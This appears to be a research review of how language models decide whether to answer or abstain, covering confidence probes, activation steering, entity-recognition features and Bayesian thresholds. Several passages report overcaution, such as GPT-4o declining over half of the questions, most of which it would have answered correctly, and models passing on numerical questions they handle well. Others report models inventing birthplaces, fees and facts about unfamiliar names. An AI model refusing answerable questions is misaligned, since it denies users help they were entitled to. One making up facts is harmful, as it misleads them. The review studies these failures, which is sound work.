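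Even after the researchers accounted for Gemma's confidence, its activations at the end of the question still helped predict which questions it would decline, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Activations just before the answer did better, at 0.77, and none of the measures of difficulty, topic or retrieval explained this extra information. Confidence and these measures therefore leave most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

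### Many refusals for a small gain in accuracy

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, yet the accuracy of its answers rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, which is a high rate of over-abstention.

Whether these refusals were worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, abstaining as GPT-4o did scores better than answering everything only if L is above about 1.5, and better than declining everything only if L is below about 2.2. Outside this narrow range, GPT-4o would have scored better by ignoring its confidence and following one of those two policies.

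GPT-4o's confidence contained enough information for it to choose better which questions to decline. On the 1,000 test questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746. (The paper also gives 0.90, apparently for the questions used for calibration.) If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence would have raised accuracy to about 82%. GPT-4o did tend to decline questions when it was less confident, but the relationship was weak enough that it lost most of the possible gain in accuracy.

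The prompt's wording probably contributed to the high abstention rate. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and that it was better to be safe than sorry. The fifth option therefore meant roughly "none of these is clearly right", which is close to "I don't know" but not the same. A model could choose it because of the warning, even when one option seemed fairly likely.

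The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. This was reasonable because about 40 abstentions are too few for a regression with this many predictors. But the exclusion limits the conclusion to models that abstain fairly often when invited to. Llama may have had equally informative confidence but not used it to abstain.

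### Steering the model's confidence

For the third phase, the researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, using only questions it had answered correctly. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high-confidence" direction. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

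Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This shows that something along that direction controls whether Gemma abstains.

The direction may not represent confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of option five, the abstention option. The direction may therefore contain a simple preference for or against option five, which would change the abstention rate regardless of Gemma's confidence in the other options.

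The researchers' follow-up analysis does not resolve this. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a shift in probability towards abstention is almost the same as abstaining more often.

Steering made Gemma much more cautious but only slightly better at choosing which questions to answer. Between the two extreme settings, the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, while the accuracy of those answers rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. If its answers were otherwise unchanged, Gemma would have correctly answered about half of the additional questions it declined.

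*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) repeated the steering on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The directions came from activations recorded before the model was told it could abstain, so they could not contain a preference for that option. One direction was specific to the probability of the answer and another to the model's stated confidence. Steering along either one changed how often the model abstained. This design gives stronger evidence that abstentions depend on confidence, though the result comes from a single model and 200 test questions.

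### Telling the model where to draw the line

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to abstain if that likelihood fell below a stated threshold. The threshold went from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

GPT-4o's refusals depended on both the threshold and its confidence, with effects of similar size. A regression on the threshold alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding the confidence measured in the first phase raised it to 0.241. The rival predictors again added little. The accuracy of the answers GPT-4o still gave rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point rise in the threshold, so its refusals were only mildly selective.

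GPT-4o did not follow the thresholds literally. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the researchers measured confidence, since they rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities and the model had no access to the rescaled values.

With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases with another model's help and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With this prompt, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.342, and adding confidence raised it only to 0.368. Confidence still affected each decision, but the prompt's wording determined whether Gemma responded to the threshold at all. Moon's smaller models were similarly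 sensitive to wording.

### Confidence that has little to do with being right

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence in words. In a separate step after the first phase, the model saw the question and its own answer, and chose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60 for the four models. The probabilities of the chosen options had higher AUROCs, between 0.63 and 0.75.

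Stated confidence still helped predict refusals after the researchers accounted for the probabilities and all the rival predictors, raising the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064. The models' decisions therefore depended partly on a signal that varied from question to question but had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

Kumaran examined this signal in eight models, four of which reason step by step before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to an imaginary user or to replace it with "I don't know". The tests covered trivia, science questions with up to ten answer options and, for the reasoning models, very hard questions without options. This range of questions addresses the earlier study's reliance on one set of trivia questions.

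Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every dataset, by 3 to 26 percentage points. A model's stated confidence predicted which answers it would withhold much better than it predicted which were wrong, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The probabilities of the answers were, on average, no better at predicting which answers a model would withhold than which were wrong. The pattern held with a neutral prompt without the cautionary wording, although the models abstained less.

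A gap of this kind could arise without any separate signal if a model's stated confidence is a rough estimate of whether it is right, and the model withholds every answer below a cutoff. Confidence would then predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that do not reason step by step and removed the part of their stated confidence that their answer probabilities could account for. If the rest were only noise in an estimate of correctness, it should have predicted neither refusals nor correctness. It still predicted refusals, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

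The activations of Gemma 4 show the same separation. A probe applied just after the model answered a trivia question, before it learned that it could abstain, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROC for the later decision was 0.68.

The rise from 0.68 to 0.94 is hard to explain if the model declines purely by category, because the category is already clear from the question. Most of the information about the decision seems to arise while the model is choosing an answer. The 0.68 is consistent with a smaller effect of the question itself.

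Kumaran calls this internal state commit-readiness, meaning how ready the model is to stand by its answer. A model that had settled firmly on a wrong answer would be ready to commit to it, so output consistency is one plausible source of commit-readiness. These findings support the view that models decide whether to guess or abstain question by question, but weaken the claim that they base that decision on how likely they are to be right.

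### When researchers control for labelled topics

SimpleQA labels each question by topic and by the type of answer it calls for, such as a number. Ackerman used these labels directly instead of relying on ten components to capture them. In the experiment, a model played a game where it could answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was for the two to get as many right as possible. The model first saw a record of how well the teammate had done on earlier questions.

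The game tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia and graduate-level science questions. Ackerman measured whether the models answered the questions they had got right in an earlier test and passed on those they had got wrong. The analysis controlled for each question's labelled topic, answer type or scientific field, its length, and how much of it was digits and symbols. For science questions, it also controlled for how hard people rated them.

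Many models still made better decisions than these features could explain, but the effect was weak. After the controls, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. When Ackerman replaced correctness with how widely a model's probability was spread over the options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This measure is fairer because it does not penalise models for being confidently wrong.

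Visible features of the question often predicted the decisions just as well or better. These included the labels and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Nearly 30% of the features that had a clear effect made models pass on questions they were good at. For instance, several models passed on trivia questions with numerical answers more often than on others, despite doing better than average on them.

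In that last result, the models followed a harmful category rule. They behaved as though numbers were hard for them, perhaps because people find numbers hard. Passing a question to a teammate differs from saying "I don't know" because it also depends on how good the teammate is. But it is still a decision about whether to answer, and it shows that a model can use both its confidence and the type of question at once.

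### Detecting a problem and answering anyway

A model may have an internal signal that it lacks an answer and still not use that signal. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) studies an alternative to refusal, where a speaker who is unsure of the details says something vaguer but true. Someone who doesn't know exactly where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still say "Australia". The retreat is named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation try to be as informative as needed while asserting only what they know.

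The researchers gave Pythia models unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". They also gave them the same sentences with invented names of a similar style. Because Pythia's training text is public, they could search it for a sample of the names. The typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, while the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

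Probes on the models' activations distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Other probes predicted whether a model was about to give a specific or a vague completion. Yet the models mostly gave specific completions for both kinds of name, and so made up birthplaces for people who don't exist. The smaller models assigned higher probability to true but vague completions than to false but specific ones, while the larger models did the opposite.

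This is weak evidence about refusals. The Pythia models were trained only to continue text, not to recognize when to decline, and in ordinary text the words "was born in" usually come before a specific place. The probes show that the models contained information about unfamiliar names, but little in their training would have made it affect what they wrote. A question-only predictor, of the kind used to measure the Approximate Question-side Effect, would also help show how much of the probes' success came from the style of the invented names.

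Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in models that had been told they could decline. They gave five reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematics problems made unsolvable by a missing or faulty detail. One problem asked for the result of an operation without defining it. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information.

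The best model abstained on 54.2% of these unanswerable problems and the worst on only 16.9%. In some failures, the model invented details, such as a delivery charge the problem never mentioned. In others, it kept returning to the missing information until it ran out of space. Meanwhile, probes on the activations became better at identifying unanswerable problems as the reasoning went on, and most were more than 80% accurate by the end.

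The researchers also interrupted the reasoning in the failed cases and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it answered "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. This probably overstates how well the models understood the problem, because a long chain of reasoning gave them many chances to give that answer. In another test, the researchers asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and they often did so correctly. Because the prompt told them the problem was unanswerable, this shows that they could find the fault when told there was one, but not that they had already noticed it.

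Liu and colleagues ran a more convincing test by building a system that monitors a model's activations as it reasons and steers it towards abstaining when they indicate an unanswerable problem. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on ordinary problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The activations therefore contained information that the models were not fully using and that could have improved their decisions.

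No model could have answered these problems, just as none could have answered the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. The experiment therefore shows that models can detect that a problem is unanswerable and still not refuse, but not that the same models would detect a gap in their own knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues come closer to testing that, because all their questions had answers.

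## The case that models learn both, and when using the category is right

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and other models seem to use both their confidence and the type of question when they decide whether to answer. A training experiment from September 2026 suggests how a model could acquire both kinds of information. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' true accuracy, as though each model had learned how often it got such questions right. On more distant questions, the predictions followed output consistency, which is high whenever a model strongly favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

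### Training models to predict their own accuracy

The researchers used about 12,000 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, mostly on science but also on subjects such as law and history, and about 120,000 medical questions from MedMCQA. They also generated 120,000 arithmetic problems, such as 48,213 × 87. They used MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems in versions with four and ten answer options, which made five datasets.

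The researchers kept whole categories out of the training data and used them for testing. These were computer science, history and philosophy in MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin in MedMCQA. In arithmetic, the only held-out category was easy multiplication, where one of the two numbers has a single digit. They picked categories on which the models were about as accurate as on the rest, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

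For each question, they calculated two numbers from the probabilities that a model assigned to the options:

accuracy = probability of the right option

output consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

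The researchers then trained a modified copy of each model, with a probe on its last layer, to predict accuracy from the question and its options. Accuracy was the only target, so the training did not directly reward the copy for predicting consistency. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so all the accuracy figures describe the original model.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. On the held-out categories, these percentages barely correlated with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73, with improvement for every model on every dataset. Some of the increase may come from replacing stated percentages with a probe, but an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so there was no better baseline.

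### Two signals

The average of 0.73 hides a difference between the datasets, which is clear in the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Held-out questions | Correlation of trained confidence with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On many of the medical questions, the model reliably chose a wrong option, so its accuracy was close to zero. Its trained confidence on these questions was often high and never fell below 25%, the score for a random guess. In arithmetic, its trained confidence on such questions was low.

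The other models mostly showed the same pattern. When Yax and colleagues subtracted the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, the average difference was −0.12 on the science and medical sets and +0.27 on arithmetic. They suspected the reason was distance from the training data, because easy multiplication closely resembles the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training set, while ophthalmology is a separate subject from the rest of medicine.

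To test this, they ran each trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic (+0.23) but consistency on the science and medical questions (−0.14). Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic (−0.13). So models follow accuracy on arithmetic only if they have trained on similar problems.

The researchers also measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar questions in each training set, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. As the distance grew, the trained confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

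Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. On science and medicine, the models later predicted their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this improvement did not carry over to the held-out subjects.

### Finer than one rule per category

In the arithmetic result, the trained confidence separated problems within a single category. All the test questions were easy multiplication, so a model that had learned one success rate for each category would have given them all the same confidence, which could not correlate with accuracy. The actual correlation was 0.99, which a simple category rule cannot explain.

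A narrower rule about the wording, such as that problems with more digits are harder, might explain some of this. The modified copy may also have learned to multiply better than the original model and so predicted when the original would choose a wrong option. The study did not include a predictor that sees only the question, so it cannot show how much the trained confidence depended on the text of the problems.

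Another experiment moved the probe from the last layer to the middle of the network, to check whether it was merely copying consistency from the last layers, where the probabilities of the options take shape. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so copying is an unlikely explanation. But the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and on arithmetic the advantage of accuracy over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Tracking accuracy therefore seems to need processing late in the network.

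### First-person and third-person self-knowledge

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person self-knowledge, because the model reads something about its own state, and accuracy tracking to third-person self-knowledge. An observer who has watched someone answer hundreds of arithmetic problems can predict which ones that person will get wrong, without any access to their thoughts. But that experience would help little in predicting the person's answers about eye diseases.

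Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mental state that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels directly but others must infer from signs such as facial expression. To show that consistency tracking involves privileged access, researchers would need to find that a model predicts its own consistency better than another model can. Yax and colleagues did not test this. Many models may be unsure about an obscure question, so an outside observer could probably predict some of a model's consistency too.

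There is more support for the idea that models learn about themselves as an outsider would. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback. Their predictions were no better than their answers to the same question about AI agents in general. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but the gains did not transfer broadly. These predictions were about conduct, and predicting factual knowledge may work differently.

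Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on models' past answers could rank answers in a new domain, but needed results from that domain to estimate how often answers there were right. They trained it on eight models' answers to MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA. It ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. But the average gap between its confidence and the actual success rate was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting its confidence with 5% of the TriviaQA questions reduced the gap to 0.031. The predictor also saw the proposed answers, so it could use its own knowledge of the facts to rank them.

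Larger models also improve less in new domains than in the ones they were trained on. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a numerical confidence. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on new questions from the training domains but by only 0.05 on questions about law, medicine and common misconceptions, and its calibration on the misconceptions got worse.

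The training targets in that study were based on how often a model repeated the same answer, adjusted to match its accuracy. The results therefore cannot show that larger models, like the ten small models, would come to follow consistency without being taught to.

### Errors that consistency misses

A model that abstains when its answers to a question vary will still give wrong answers that it repeats consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* by sampling 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. As models in the Qwen and Llama families got larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

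The researchers then tested several ways of detecting errors in four models. A method based on the spread of meanings among sampled answers had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent, but between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly chance or worse, when the errors were self-consistent.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors internally, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. This may be too pessimistic, since Tan and colleagues' probes on hidden states reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors, even when trained on a different dataset. However, these probes read the model's state after it had answered, whereas Yax and colleagues' models had to predict their accuracy before answering.

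Stated confidence may also contain information that consistency between samples lacks. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions each. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.95, against 0.78 for consistency, although both figures are rough because there were so few errors.

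A second model can also help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues found that adding a probe on another model's hidden states improved detection of these errors in all four models they tested.

Signals based on a model's record in one subject have a different weakness, since they do not transfer to other subjects. A model that has learned which arithmetic problems it gets wrong gains no comparable record for medicine. If it abstained based on trained confidence, it could decline the arithmetic problems it would get wrong and still confidently give wrong answers about medicine.

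It is uncertain how much of this applies to refusals. The ten models mostly had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to 4 bits per parameter. The models answered only multiple-choice questions, with no option to abstain.

### The category as a prior

Yax and colleagues speculate that the best self-knowledge would combine the general signal with a record of performance in familiar domains. Probability theory supports this. A good reasoner would start with the success rate for questions of that kind, called a prior, and then adjust it using evidence about the particular answer.

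Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. The odds of being right are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the evidence occurs with right answers divided by the rate at which it occurs with wrong ones. If a model gives the same answer five times in a row for 60% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, the likelihood ratio of this repetition is 2.

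In the example of two domains with 100 questions each, the model gets 80% right in A and 20% right in B. The odds of a correct answer in A are 4 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 8 to 1, or 89%. In B the odds are 1 to 4, and the same ratio raises them to 1 to 2, or 33%. With a threshold of 50%, the model should answer the question in A and decline the one in B, even though the evidence for the two answers is equally strong.

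A model that declines more often in its weak domains is therefore not necessarily following a crude rule. It may be weighing each answer correctly and requiring stronger evidence where it is usually wrong. If π is the prior and an error costs L points, answering pays when

likelihood ratio > L × (1 − π) / π.

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Likelihood ratio needed in A | Likelihood ratio needed in B |
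|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 36 |

At every penalty, the model needs evidence 16 times stronger to answer in B than in A. With a penalty of 1, it should answer in A even when the evidence is somewhat unfavourable.

This reasoning uses the prior only once. If a model's confidence already reflects its success rate in the domain, lowering it again because the domain is weak would make the model too cautious. But output consistency does not include the success rate, so a consistency of 0.9 might mean that an answer is very likely to be right in a strong domain and probably wrong in a weak one. Confidence that is calibrated only on average can have the same problem. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) points out that it can be too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals.

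Kumaran and colleagues calibrated their confidence scores on all questions together, not within each topic, so the scores could be too high or too low for a given topic. After they accounted for confidence, topic and type still influenced refusals, and some of that influence could be a sensible correction for these errors.

For some questions, the prior may be all that a model has. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, one model's confidence separated right from wrong answers well in applied subjects (AUROC 0.889) but no better than chance in natural science (0.485). If confidence carries no information about the individual answer, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a model with no other evidence does best to guess or abstain based on its success rate for the category.

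Adding evidence about individual answers to the category helps when such evidence is available. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, calibrated confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers within each topic, then also within groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it had considered several plausible answers. Compared with using topics alone, this reduced the Brier error, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, by 4.5% to 15% on four datasets.

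In the computer security results, 74.7% of answers with 70–80% confidence after the topic adjustment were right, so the confidence looked accurate. But only 50.0% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These correspond to likelihood ratios for a right answer of about 1/3 and 3.3.

Suppose an error loses 3 points, so the threshold for answering is 0.75. Giving all these answers would score about −0.01 points per question. Withholding the roughly 39% where the model had considered several possibilities would raise the score to 0.38. The scores came from a procedure outside the model, so this is evidence of what a model could gain by using both kinds of information, but not evidence that its refusals already use both.

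### Telling a sensible prior from a crude rule

A model that combines its prior and its evidence perfectly can still behave exactly like one with a category rule. Repeating the same answer five times, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, would divide the 200 questions like this:

| Domain and evidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, same answer five times | 48 | 6 | 89% |
| A, answer varies | 32 | 14 | 70% |
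| B, same answer five times | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| B, answer varies | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |

With a threshold of 50%, the best policy is to answer every question in A and none in B, whether or not the answer varies. With a threshold of 75%, the model that uses the evidence declines the questions in A where its answer varies, while a model following the category rule still answers all of A because its overall success rate there is 80%.

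Strong evidence should also override a poor prior. The model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln should still answer questions about him. Finally, a sensible prior has to match the model's actual record. Several models in Ackerman's experiment skipped numerical trivia questions even though they were good at them.

### When errors cost more in some domains

Different domains may also justify different thresholds. A wrong answer to a practice algebra problem does little harm, but a wrong drug dose can kill. Even if the model is 80% likely to be right in both cases, it may be best to answer the algebra question and decline the medical one.

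*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates each of 15,000 questions by how much an error would matter. Language models estimated this by comparing four questions at a time and choosing the ones where a failure would matter most and least. For 1,500 questions, 25 people made similar comparisons, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking.

The benchmark also includes a cost C for declining a question that has an answer, since the user may have to seek help elsewhere. Declining such a question scores −C instead of 0, so answering pays when the probability of being right, p, satisfies

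p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

If C is zero, this is the ordinary answer threshold. The researchers mostly set C to 2, which makes the threshold 25% when the penalty for an error is 3 points and 85% when it is 19 points.

Half of the questions have no proper answer, and a model earns a point for declining to answer one. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 61%. Its overall utility score was still slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735) because it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the more cautious Gemini 3.6 Flash in domains with small penalties for errors, but lost more in domains with large ones.

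Models do not seem to work out suitable thresholds reliably. Lei and colleagues told four models to assess the risk of each question before answering. Compared with a simple reminder that they could refuse, this raised one model's utility score and lowered the other three. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' decisions to abstain barely changed as the stated penalty for an error rose, even when prompted to use their confidence.

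An earlier experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in combining several steps, because models that could judge a gamble often failed to apply the same reasoning while answering a question. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on hard science questions. Right answers earned nothing and errors lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6–42% of the time. When the researchers removed the science question and presented the choice as a simple gamble, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

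If a model is especially cautious about medicine, its caution may suit the harm that medical errors can do, even if the model did not estimate that harm. Its developer may have trained it to be careful with medical questions. That rule could be good, but it would not adapt if a user asked the same medical question for a quiz.

### Known answers in weak domains

The main objection to using the category as a prior is that the model withholds correct answers it could have given. In the example with a likelihood ratio of 2, it declines all 20 questions in B that it would have answered correctly. This is the best policy given its evidence, because answering even the 36 most promising questions would give 12 right answers and 24 wrong ones. But someone who mainly asks about B gets no answers to those questions.

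With better evidence about individual answers, the model could answer some of these questions. Suppose a signal occurs with 60% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. In B, it would occur with 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so answering those 16 questions would add 8 points at a penalty of 1. The model would still decline 8 questions that it could have answered correctly.

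Narrower categories can also help. If a model gets 20% of history questions right but 80% of those about American presidents, it should use the higher figure for a question about Lincoln. But a question belongs to many overlapping categories, and the narrowest may contain too few examples to give a reliable success rate. Fedorova and colleagues' method allows for the overlap by checking calibration within every group, but someone still has to choose the groups.

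Deciding by confidence alone would not necessarily give better results in weak domains. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) studied programs that classify images and text and abstain when their confidence is low. Abstaining raised their average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and for some groups it made the remaining answers less accurate. When the researchers trained programs to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in each group.

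## Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model that knows little history but does know about Abraham Lincoln could follow a rule between the two policies, answering when it recognises the person or thing named in a question and declining when it doesn't. This rule separates Lincoln from an obscure general, which deciding by topic would not do, but it is coarser than deciding by question because the model would answer anything about Lincoln, including questions whose answers it may not know, such as the name of his barber.

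Answering only when the name is familiar would often work, since models tend to have learned more about names they recognise. But a model following this rule would make up facts about familiar names, and would occasionally decline a question about an unfamiliar name that it could have answered.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, gave the first detailed account of such a mechanism. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

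They looked for signs of recognition with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers scored each feature as follows:

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The feature for known names was chosen by finding each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and taking the feature whose lowest score was highest, so that it worked for all four. The feature for unknown names was chosen the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name feature responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, *20 Angry Men*. Because each feature works for both athletes and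 films, neither simply represents a topic.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot, but the features also affected the chatbot's refusals. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time on 100 questions about unknown names, and made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

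These additions were about twice as large as the model's normal activations at that point, so they show effects the features can have but may not usually have. In a more convincing test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer represent anything along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply.

These results suggest that the model uses a rule narrower than topic. They don't show whether that rule depends on recognising the name or on knowing the particular fact, because the experiment compared names about which the model knew several facts with names about which it apparently knew none. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made the model attend less to the name when retrieving facts about it, so some of the extra refusals may have come from a failure to find the answer.

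Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about individual answers. In Gemma 2B, an older model, one feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 among the questions the model answered. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. It may carry information about the individual question, but it may also respond to obscure names. Either way, it didn't stop the model from giving those wrong answers.

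### Refusal as the default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They mapped which features led the model to produce a particular word, then changed some of those features to test the map. One question asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. It apologised and said it could find no record of him. The mechanism seems to work like this:

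1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user turn on a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, push in the same direction.
3. When the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball".

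When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening those features on the Jordan question sometimes made the model reply with a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

Other results fit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also studied only a few prompts, so their results can't show how many of the model's refusals arise this way.

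The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model declined to answer that question when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough.

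A topic rule can't easily explain this contrast, because the two questions differ only in the name. If the model had judged its confidence about the paper itself, it might have declined both. The example therefore favours the recognition rule. But the weaker activity for Karpathy suggests a graded signal, so a stricter cut-off might have prevented the error.

### Familiarity and the decision to decline

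In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found similar results in newer models. Probes on hidden states could distinguish real names from invented ones in every model family tested, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions without special training. Adding or subtracting a single "familiarity" direction in its activations could raise its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lower its rate on unknown names from 73% to zero.

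The other models could therefore tell familiar names from invented ones, but they did not use that difference to decide when to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people and projects, found the same split in behaviour. Refusals became rarer as names became better known, but some models never declined and wrote confident biographies of people they didn't know.

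A small replication in Gemma 2 2B, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, shows that recognition doesn't depend on having the right fact. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the recognition features still worked on this wrong answer.

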